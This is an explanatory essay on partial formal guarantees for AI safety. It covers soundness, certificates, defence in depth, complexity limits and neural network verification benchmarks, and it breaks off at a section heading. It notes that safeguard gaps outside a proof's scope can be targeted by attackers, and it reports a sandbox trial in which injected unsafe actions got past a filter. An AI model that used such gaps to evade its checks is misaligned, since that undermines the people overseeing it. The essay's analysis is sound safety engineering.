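# Combining partial proofs of AI safety: restricted models, input classes and bounded computation

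## Partial guarantees and layers of defence: the basic ideas

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets an exactly stated requirement. Engineers use it for safety-critical software, and researchers have extended it to neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). For a capable AI system, a proof that covers every possible input is usually infeasible. Narrower proofs exist for small or specially built models, for particular sets of inputs, or for the first hundred steps of a running system. Such a proof is a partial guarantee. It shows that a stated property holds for a stated system, set of inputs and number of steps, under stated assumptions.

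Relying on partial guarantees requires combining several of them, usually with tests and monitoring, into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The hard part is judging when the guarantees are sufficient together. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from nuclear engineering and accident research, where people have worked with imperfect layers of protection for decades.

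### Proof and test

Verification starts from a specification, an exact statement of the property to be proved. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on verifying and constructing systems, describes verification as determining whether a system has a given property when it runs in a given environment. The environment is easy to overlook, but a proof that a braking controller stops a car within 40 metres on dry asphalt does not show that it will do so on ice.

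The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very small example of a specification. The system is the function f(x) = x. The input may be any number within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. This property is false because 0.99 is a permitted input and gives an output of 0.99. Such an input is called a counterexample. If the output only has to be at least 0.9, the property is true and can be proved in one line, since every permitted x is at least 0.9 and the output equals x.

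That line covers infinitely many inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a simple example where this difference matters. A system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold, 0 otherwise. It counts as acceptable if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so a threshold of 0.04 passes and a threshold of 0.06 fails. Systems with these two thresholds disagree only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. Nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give identical results for both, and so would a million tests that all missed that interval. Reading the threshold in the program shows whether the system is acceptable. A large neural network has no single number to read, which is much of the reason verification is difficult.

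This weakness of testing affects safety claims more than claims about ability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do, including under conditions that the evaluation left out. If a system scores 99.9%, the 0.1% of cases it fails are therefore more informative than the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures. Finding no risks this way does not show that the risks are low, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

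However, a test can run the actual system on the actual hardware, while a proof concerns a mathematical description of it. A tester can also notice bad behaviour that nobody had thought to specify. As Koomullil (2026) explains in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, one can prove that a given calculation on a language model's output is correct, such as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. Proving that a medical diagnosis is right would require a formal description of the world, and Koomullil does not attempt it.

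One of Koomullil's trials shows the gap between the specification and what people want. In a file-system sandbox, a filter with machine-checked conditions blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28%. The filter missed the other third, even though its proofs were valid, because the declared conditions did not describe those actions fully enough.

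### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and returns a verdict. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the verdict is "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true property.

Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take, gives a verifier that is sound but not complete. Suppose a program computes x − x for x between 0 and 1, and the specification requires an output of at most 0.5. The output is always 0, so the property holds. The interval verifier treats the two occurrences of x as separate quantities, each between 0 and 1, and concludes only that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it returns "unknown". It cannot certify a falsehood, because the real outputs always lie inside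 its bounds. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural networks' decisions, similarly describes how bounds that enclose the true values make a certificate trustworthy but may be too loose to prove something true.

One remedy is to split the input set into pieces. With x between 0 and 0.5, the interval bound on x − x is −0.5 to 0.5. The other half gives the same bound, so a single split proves the property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a general method of this kind, branch and bound, which divides a problem repeatedly until sound methods that need little computation can handle the parts. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, but it needs more pieces and more computing time.

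A procedure can also be complete without being sound. Agarwal's example is a verifier that always answers "aligned". It rejects no good system, but it approves a threshold of 0.99 as well as one of 0.04. Soundness is essential for an assurance case because an unsound verifier may certify a dangerous system, whereas an incomplete one wastes effort and turns away good systems. Papers use the labels "false positive" and "false negative" differently. *FAME* calls a wrongly certified property a false positive, whereas *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls the same mistake, a missed violation, a false negative.

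A verifier that is sound on paper can also have programming errors, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark to catch them. Every property in it is false, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug. Some of the counterexamples are deliberately hard for standard attack methods to find.

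### The record of a guarantee

A certificate is a verifier's statement that the property holds within a given scope, meaning the systems, inputs and steps that the guarantee covers. The word "verified" alone conveys almost none of this, so a usable certificate needs a record with six entries. The table fills in these entries for the one-line proof about f(x) = x.

| Entry | What it fixes | The certificate for f(x) = x |
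|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact program or set of trained weights | f(x) = x, version 1 |
| Property | The specification | The output is at least 0.9 |
| Input set | The inputs that the proof covers | Every x from 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Horizon | The number of steps for which the guarantee holds | One evaluation |
| Assumptions | Conditions that the proof takes for granted | Exact arithmetic; the x that arrives is the x that the sensor measured |
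| Trusted base | Everything that must work for the proof to apply in practice | The proof and its checking, the compiler, the processor, the sensor interface |

Even this certificate can fail in practice. Many computers store numbers in 32 bits, and the 32-bit number nearest to 0.9 is about 0.89999998, so an input of exactly 0.9 produces an output slightly below the requirement. The one-line proof is still correct, but it assumes exact arithmetic, which that machine does not use. The discrepancy can be much more serious with neural networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* constructs networks that behave differently when deployed than in the full-precision form that verifiers analyse, and every sound verifier known to the researchers gives wrong results for them.

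The horizon matters when a system runs repeatedly. A program that starts at 0.9 and subtracts 0.01 at every step stays at or above 0.8 for ten steps and falls below it on the eleventh. A certificate with a horizon of ten steps is correct but doesn't help someone who runs the program for a day. The version entry also limits what the certificate covers, because retraining produces a different system and the old proof may not apply to it.

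Koomullil has proposed a similar record, the Universal Assurance Card, for individual responses of a language model. Its fields include scope, evidence, freshness and provenance, and it gives one of four verdicts, including "Partial" and "Abstain". So far it is a design written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and Koomullil had not yet compiled it when the paper appeared. The reasoning behind the card is that readers can inspect and reject named assumptions, which is hard to do with a single confidence score. This applies equally to a record of a whole proof.

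The remainder consists of the situations that can arise in use but fall outside the scope of every guarantee in the set. In the example, x = 1.2 belongs to the remainder if the sensor can deliver it. The function still behaves well on that input, returning 1.2. Some situations in the remainder may therefore be harmless, but finding out which ones takes other evidence.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

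Defence in depth is the use of several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The idea comes from military strategy, where several lines of defence delay an attacker more reliably than a single strong one. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the nuclear use of the metaphor in the NRC's *Defense in Depth*. He starts with the trench systems of the First World War, then turns to the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, where those responsible for safety feared an explosive release of radiation. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to date from 1958, also at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the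 Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

The term has never had one fixed meaning. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, went through NRC documents from the 1950s onwards and found that their writers had defined it to suit the purpose at hand. A clear version is in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which an advisory group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It has five levels:

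1. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control and monitoring systems detect and correct it when it occurs.
3. Engineered safety systems handle the accidents that designers foresaw.
4. Accident management limits severe accidents.
5. Emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from a release of radioactive material.

When one level fails, the next takes over. The group calls the independence of the levels a key element, and warns that a fire, flood or earthquake could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. It also says that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant with one missing. An AI developer might be similarly tempted to excuse a weak proof by pointing to the monitor behind it.

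The best-known picture of layered defence is the Swiss cheese model of the psychologist James Reason. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the model took about ten years to develop and owes much to the direct influence of John Wreathall. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) compares each defence to a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason attributes the holes partly to active failures, such as slips and rule violations by people on the spot, and partly to latent conditions, which result from earlier decisions about design, staffing or procedures and may lie dormant for years. A false assumption in a safety proof is like a latent condition because it does no harm until the system receives an input for which the assumption matters.

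The Swiss cheese model fits AI less well in one respect, because its holes line up by chance, while somebody who wants to misuse an AI system can keep trying inputs until one passes every layer. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how people interpret the image, observes that it draws attention to randomness as opposed to deliberate action. When a layer is backed by a proof, the holes outside the proof's scope are fixed and recorded, so a designer can place another layer behind them, and an attacker who obtains the record can target them. Neither the designer nor the attacker can see a hole inside the scope, caused by a wrong assumption or a fault in the trusted base, until something goes wrong.

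The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates layered defence for AI with a Swiss cheese diagram and compares it with using vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. One of its examples combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. The protection such a combination gives depends heavily on whether the layers fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided.

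### Coverage and redundancy

An added layer increases coverage if it protects situations that no other layer protects, and redundancy if it protects situations that another layer already handles. Coverage is the share of possible situations, or of those expected in use, that lies inside at least one scope. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, describes layers that mainly increase coverage, because they address different failure modes and fill one another's gaps. The ship in Drouin and colleagues' account illustrates redundancy. It is less likely to lose all power with four reasonably reliable engines than with one excellent engine, and mixing engine types makes total failure rarer still. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends similar variety in AI, with safeguards that rely on partly independent observations and models, so that one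 corrupted sensor or learned component cannot defeat them all.

Suppose an AI system can fail in 100 ways, numbered 1 to 100. Layer A provably blocks failures 1 to 70, and layer B provably blocks failures 41 to 90.

| Cases | Number of cases | Blocked by | Still blocked if A's proof is wrong |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1–40 | 40 | A only | No |
| 41–70 | 30 | A and B | Yes |
| 71–90 | 20 | B only | Yes |
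| 91–100 | 10 | Neither | No |

Layers A and B together cover 90 of the 100 cases, but both cover only 30 of them. Of the other 60, 40 depend on A's proof alone and 20 on B's. If an error in A's proof makes the whole layer useless, those 40 cases lose their protection and, with the 10 that neither layer covers, half of the 100 are open. The same kind of error in B's proof would expose 20. Reporting only the total of 90 in a safety argument would hide this dependence on single proofs.

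The sizes of the layers do not determine how many cases are covered twice or left open. If B blocked cases 51 to 100, every case would be covered and only 20 would be covered twice. If it blocked cases 1 to 50, 50 would be covered twice and 30 left open. With layers of 70 and 50, each extra case covered twice leaves one more case open, so a designer has to decide which matters more. The usual shortcut hides this trade-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that everyone recommends layers without saying what a layer is worth. It gives the standard calculation, which is to multiply the layers' miss rates, provided that the layers fail independently. Here A misses 30% and B misses 50%, so the product predicts 15 open cases. The true number is 10 in the original arrangement and could be anything from 0 to 30 in others.

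For a real system, someone has to compile the list of possible failures, and nuclear engineers treat this as a task in itself. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) sets out a method for checking how comprehensive a plant's defences are, based on specified challenges to its safety functions and the mechanisms behind them. For a general-purpose AI system, any list will probably be incomplete, and the cases on it will not be equally common. If cases 91 to 100 were the uncovered ones and made up 40% of the failures met in use, coverage would be 90% of the listed cases but 60% of the failures that occur.

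To judge whether A and B together are enough, we therefore need facts that neither proof contains: how often the ten open cases arise, how much harm they do, how likely A's proof is to be wrong, and whether the same mistake would also defeat B.

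## Why complete proofs are out of reach and what that leaves

Two results from theoretical computer science limit what a verifier can do. No known method is fast in every case for neural networks of a common type, and no method, however long it runs, gives the right answer in every case for arbitrary computer programs. Neither result rules out a proof about one particular system, although people often cite both as evidence that nobody can prove an AI system safe.

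### The cost of checking a neural network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights set in training, adds them up, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The running example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is a network with only two ReLU nodes. Its output, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), always equals its input, x.

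A verifier can analyse such a network case by case. A ReLU node is active if its sum is at least 0 and inactive otherwise. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard fast method, can determine whether any permitted input gives a forbidden output. But n nodes have 2ⁿ combinations of states. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 ReLU nodes each, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

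Good verifiers skip most of these combinations, but Katz and colleagues argued that no verifier can be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this assumption, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven.

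The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Let an input of 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false". Then 1 − x means "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true and 0 if all three are false. A puzzle with 50 conditions of this form becomes a network that adds up 50 such terms, and the total is 50 only if every condition holds. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the network can output 50 could therefore quickly solve the puzzle, and puzzles of this type are NP-complete.

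*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in the original proof. The first arose because inputs to a network are real numbers, so the construction has to exclude solutions that lie between true and false. The second was that Katz and colleagues had not shown that a counterexample, where one exists, is short enough to write down and check quickly. The result held after these repairs, and the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

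Sälzer and Lange also show that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU nodes, not from the infinite number of possible real-valued inputs. If the number of nodes stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of combinations of active and inactive nodes is also limited. Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but a proof that there is none may be extremely long.

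NP-completeness describes how worst-case verification effort grows across a family of networks, but it sets no minimum effort for any single network. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their verifier could ignore many ReLU nodes, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more.

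### Rice's theorem and deployed models

The situation is worse for programs in general. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

To see why, suppose that a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever issue a dangerous command. For any harmless program X, we could write a new program that runs X and then issues the dangerous command. The new program is dangerous exactly if X finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. The theorem does not rule out checking facts about a program's text, such as its length, or proving that a particular program is harmless. For example, it is easy to prove this for a program whose only instruction is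 to print 0.

A deployed language model usually has a fixed context, which is the greatest length of text it can take in, and calculates with finite precision, so it has finitely many possible inputs. In principle, a computer could try each one and settle any question about the model's output, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and a context of only 1,000 fragments, the number of inputs has about 4,700 digits, and trying them all would take too much computation.

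The first version of Agarwal's paper applies Rice's theorem to transformers, the networks behind most language models. But the proofs it cites assume something that a model with fixed context and finite precision lacks, such as unlimited precision or as much room for step-by-step reasoning as the computation needs. Verification still requires very large computing resources under some weaker assumptions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a result that deciding even simple properties of a simplified type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm exists in that case, but it may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

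### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal combines the computational limits with an argument about testing. The conclusion is a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, general and tractable at once. A general verifier is complete and covers all possible inputs, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. The argument first appeared in March 2026 as *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, and Agarwal revised it in May as *No Certificate for Alignment*.

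The computational half needs four premises:

1. Alignment is a non-trivial property of behaviour.
2. The verifier must decide it over all inputs.
3. The systems to be verified include ReLU networks.
4. P ≠ NP.

A sound and general verifier would then have to solve an NP-hard problem, so it could not be tractable. This half of the argument is well supported because it restates the result of Katz and colleagues as a claim about certificates.

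The other half concerns evidence, and its premises are more open to dispute:

1. A tractable verifier can make only finitely many queries, each of which consists of giving the system an input and observing the output.
2. For any such set of queries, some other system gives the same answers to them and behaves differently elsewhere.
3. Alignment depends on the behaviour elsewhere.

An aligned and a misaligned system can then answer every query identically, so the verifier has to give both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

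We can calculate this uncertainty for the threshold classifier from the previous section, which outputs 1 above a certain number and 0 below it. Any n queries divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which has a length of 1/(n + 1) or more. If the threshold lies in that interval, the answers do not show where. The best guess is the middle, which can be wrong by 1/(2(n + 1)). With nine queries this is 0.05, the share of wrong outputs allowed in the example. Nineteen queries reduce it to 0.025.

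Agarwal's proof of this bound places the threshold after the queries are fixed. A tester who chooses each query based on the last answer can do much better. If the first query, at 0.5, returns 1, the threshold must lie below 0.5 and the next query goes to 0.25. Nine such queries leave a possible error of about 0.001. We can therefore conclude little from the bound about testers who adapt, at least for threshold classifiers. The general conclusion still holds for a large network, because its faults need not lie on one side of a boundary, and if a fault is confined to a tiny region, answers elsewhere do not help the tester find it.

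The May version drops the March version's third barrier, which was about internal representations, and keeps only the other two. Swapping two nodes in a layer, along with their connections, swaps their internal values but leaves every output unchanged. The original and swapped networks therefore also behave identically under every new condition. Agarwal nevertheless argued that one might be aligned and the other misaligned, because internal structure determines how a system reacts to new conditions. Agarwal's evidence came mostly from systems that agree on their training data, which is much weaker than agreeing on every input. The March theorem was also contradictory, because it required alignment to depend only on behaviour yet differ between networks that behave identically.

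In a paragraph missing from the revision, the March version also recommends defence in depth, combining proofs over bounded sets of inputs with statistical testing and audits of the network's internals. Agarwal calls this a rational response to the impossibility, not a way around it, and gives no method for judging when the layers are enough.

### Verifiers that read the weights

Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the theorem about evidence accounts only for queries. The March proof assumes that two systems with the same answers give the verifier the same information. This is true if the verifier sees only outputs, but one that reads the weights has more information, because two networks that behave differently must have different weights or a different structure.

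A proof based on a network's structure can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, if the network's last operation replaces every number below 0 with 0 and every number above 1 with 1, then its output lies between 0 and 1 for every real-valued input, and proving this takes no queries. Interval bound propagation extends this reasoning to other properties by applying interval arithmetic layer by layer in a single pass through the network.

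The trilemma still holds, but mainly because of its computational half. If P ≠ NP, a sound and tractable verifier that reads the weights will fail to certify some systems that deserve it. This limit is weaker than the word "impossible" suggests, because the verifier can still be sound and fast and cover every input if its users accept the answer "unknown" for some good systems. Agarwal acknowledges this in a remark in the March version. The half about evidence applies in full to outside auditors who can query a model but cannot see its weights.

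Agarwal also suggests that a bounded set of inputs makes verification both sound and tractable. This is doubtful as a general claim, because the problem is NP-complete even on bounded sets, as stated in the March version. In practice, a small set of inputs helps by fixing many nodes as either active or inactive. For example, a node that computes ReLU(x − 5) is inactive for every x between 0 and 1, so the verifier needs no separate case for it. How much this reduces the work depends on the network and the set of inputs.

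### Systems that always halt

One response to Rice's theorem is to stop trying to verify arbitrary systems. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI from a finite set of operations with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. It also proposes that every system should halt, which a step counter can enforce.

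Melo and colleagues' main example is a feed-forward network. Data passes through a fixed number of layers, each of which takes a fixed amount of computation, so the network always halts. A verifier can in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits, which they call decidable but intractable. They would therefore restrict systems further, so that the number of possible states is nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, with about 32 final states for human specialists to examine. They also warn that putting a halting model inside an agent's loop can produce a system that never halts, unless the loop has its own limit.

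Halting is a convenient property to build on because composition preserves it. If two components halt, running one after the other also halts. Many safety properties are not preserved this way. For example, two components may each keep a dose at or below 1 unit, but a system that adds their outputs can deliver 2 units. Most of the developer's work is therefore finding operations that preserve the particular property at issue.

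A program's properties can be undecidable even if it always halts. For example, a program could take a number t, run another program X for t steps, and output 1 if X has finished by then. It halts for every t, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether X ever finishes, which is the halting problem. The proposal therefore needs finitely many inputs as well as guaranteed halting. A system that runs indefinitely can still be proved safe if every step preserves a safe condition.

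Melo and colleagues also describe a system that doesn't require verifying the network. A judge function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fixed output that the judge accepts. The system therefore always satisfies the judge, however the network behaves. But someone has to write a judge that captures what people want, and the system has to run it on every output. The team also states that decidability does not guarantee alignment.

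### Fixed systems and self-modifying ones

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness does not make verification possible. The reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures.

The proof is similar to the one for Rice's theorem. One can write a logical statement that describes a program's complete run. A table that records the program's memory at each step satisfies the statement only if the program finishes. Each table is finite, but there is no limit on its size, so a search for one may never end. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no general method can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations.

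Certifying one fixed system on one fixed computer does not require such a method, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that this narrower question is decidable. Certifying every configuration up to a stated size is also decidable, since there are finitely many. Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking a single finite structure can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. That result concerns the worst case over a very expressive specification language, and a simple specification, such as a maximum dose, may be far easier to check.

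The reply is stronger against systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. "This program is safe exactly if its successor is safe" is then a property of behaviour. If the rule sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some further technical conditions, Rice's theorem applies to this property, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step will preserve safety.

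A system can sometimes be proved to stay safe even if its behaviour never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the behaviour eventually settles therefore does not follow. Suppose a program is safe if it always gives an answer and never answers 5. An update rule changes each answer of 0 to 1, each 1 to 0 and each 2 to 5, and leaves other answers alone. A program that always answers 2 becomes unsafe after one update. One that always answers 0 switches between 0 and 1 with every update, so its behaviour never settles, but a one-line proof shows that it stays safe. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it does not rule out a proof about this one.

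For a developer, self-modification mostly changes when verification has to happen. The developer can stop the system after each change and verify the new version before it runs, but Gumbau Mezquita points out that this sacrifices availability. If the system keeps running during verification, it acts for a while without a valid certificate. The developer can instead restrict the changes. If the system can only switch between ten stored versions, it needs ten proofs, and the developer can prepare them all in advance.

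### The case against general guarantees

Großmann (preprint, November 2026) argues more broadly against treating alignment as a problem that can be solved once. People disagree about values and change their minds, so the target is unclear. Even with an agreed target, general guarantees are unavailable for the computational reasons above. A perfectly aligned system could still cause harm through its interactions with other systems and with institutions.

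Großmann concedes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. The disagreement with people who rely on partial guarantees is therefore mostly about what those guarantees don't cover. Großmann points out that rare failures add up with use. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 100 times in 100 million. A valid proof rules out the specified failure within its scope, however often people use the system, but failures the proof doesn't cover can still add up.

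Großmann raises a similar objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The resulting guarantees, he objects, depend on the specification and on the accuracy of the world model. This is correct, and it applies to every proof about a system's effects on the world. The problem is less serious when the world model is easier to test. For example, a model of how a pump delivers liquid is easier to test than a model of how society will react to a new technology.

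Gumbau Mezquita's paper, Großmann's paper and both versions of Agarwal's are unreviewed preprints. Katz and colleagues presented their work at a verification conference in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange published theirs in a journal. Melo and colleagues' 2024 paper is also a preprint, but a later version appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The contested steps are short enough for readers to check, as the update rule above illustrates.

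### Choosing what to give up

A developer has to decide which part of a complete proof to give up. A model that sets the dose rate of an infusion pump, for example, might have the specification that the rate never exceeds a limit.

The developer could restrict the model by using a network with only a few hundred nodes, or one whose last operation caps the dose. The proof may then cover every input, but the small network may control the pump less well, and a cap does not prevent a dose that is too low.

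Another option is to keep the larger model and prove safety for only some inputs. The proof might cover heart rates from 40 to 180 and a stated range of patient weights. It would not cover readings outside those ranges, so the pump needs a way to detect them and respond safely.

A proof that covers only a limited running time might show that the dose stays within the safe range for the next 100 adjustments, after which the pump must stop or obtain a new proof. This suits a model whose errors build up slowly, but only if stopping is safe, and it is not safe for some drugs.

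If none of these proofs is feasible, the developer can accept statistical evidence. Tests on a random sample of patients can bound the failure rate among similar patients with stated confidence. The tests cannot rule out failure on a rare combination of readings, and the bound no longer holds if the pump is used at a hospital with different patients.

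## Restricting the model

A developer can restrict a model by keeping the network small enough for a verifier to check, building it so that its structure guarantees the property, or replacing it with something simpler, such as a decision tree. A large language model meets none of these restrictions, so developers usually add a verified component to a large system as a guard that overrides the unverified model when necessary.

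### The ACAS Xu networks

The 45 collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified come from a prototype of a system called ACAS Xu. An earlier design stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer. The developers therefore trained the networks to approximate the table, and all 45 fit in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set in training.

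The five inputs give the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

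Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, including the following:

- If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.
- If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict".
- If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn.
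- If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn.

The annual verification competition still uses these networks. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it checks four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled every task within the 116-second limit, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Some counterexamples are not faults, because Katz and colleagues originally exempted some networks from some properties.

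Even a full set of proofs would not show that two aircraft never collide. Each advisory changes the aircraft's path, and the path determines the next inputs, so a proof about collisions also needs a model of how the aircraft move. Sasaki and colleagues reported in 2026 on a separate competition that covers such closed-loop properties, which concern a network together with the system it controls.

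The networks could be this small because other equipment had already reduced the situation to five numbers. A network that works from a camera image has thousands of inputs and has to do that reduction itself.

### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP 2025 ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks and had nine more benchmarks in an extended track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular tasks, or 95%. About 40% of those tasks came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Excluding safeNLP, α,β-CROWN settled 92%. The table gives its results on six benchmarks from both tracks.

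| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| ViT (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

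The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every task for networks with up to 67 million parameters and two inputs, but left more than a third of the tasks unsettled for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Its success on VGGNet16 is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of those tasks allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformer tasks are harder than average because the benchmark's designers removed those that a simple method could prove.

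How hard a network is to verify also depends on its form, not just on the function it computes. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to make them harder to verify without changing the function they compute, and the verifier α,β-CROWN settled only 78% of its tasks. A developer who wants a proof should therefore choose a form that suits the verifier.

Restricting a model can make it less accurate. The ViT benchmark limits its transformers to two or three layers, and they classify about 60% and 62% of test images correctly. Ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same ten-class dataset. Part of the gap probably comes from training the benchmark's networks to resist small changes to the image.

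A network that is easy to analyse may still lack the property to be proved. In a traffic sign benchmark, most or all of the networks' parameters are either 1 or −1, which makes the networks compact. The verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 tasks and proved the property for none.

Verifiers also give wrong answers. The organisers counted 62 incorrect verdicts or missing counterexamples in the regular track when they required every counterexample to violate the property exactly on their own machines. The count rose to 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth to account for rounding differences between machines. Most of these came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and reports a property as true if it finds no violation, so it is not claimed to be sound. With the tolerance, CORA had 20 errors, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17 and PyRAT 2, while α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none.

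The stricter count is too low because it leaves out the 12 proofs that NeuralSAT reported and the 18 that CORA reported on the benchmark in which every property is false. A developer who relies on a single verifier should therefore check how it performs on problems with known answers.

The next round took place in Lisbon in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same aim of comparing the scalability and speed of tools on standard hardware.

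Language models are far larger than any model in the 2025 benchmarks. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the transformers in the ViT benchmark. Even a language model that runs on a phone typically has a billion or more. The tasks also differ, since most of the image tasks involve checking only whether a small change to one picture can alter its label.

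### Monotone and Lipschitz-bounded networks

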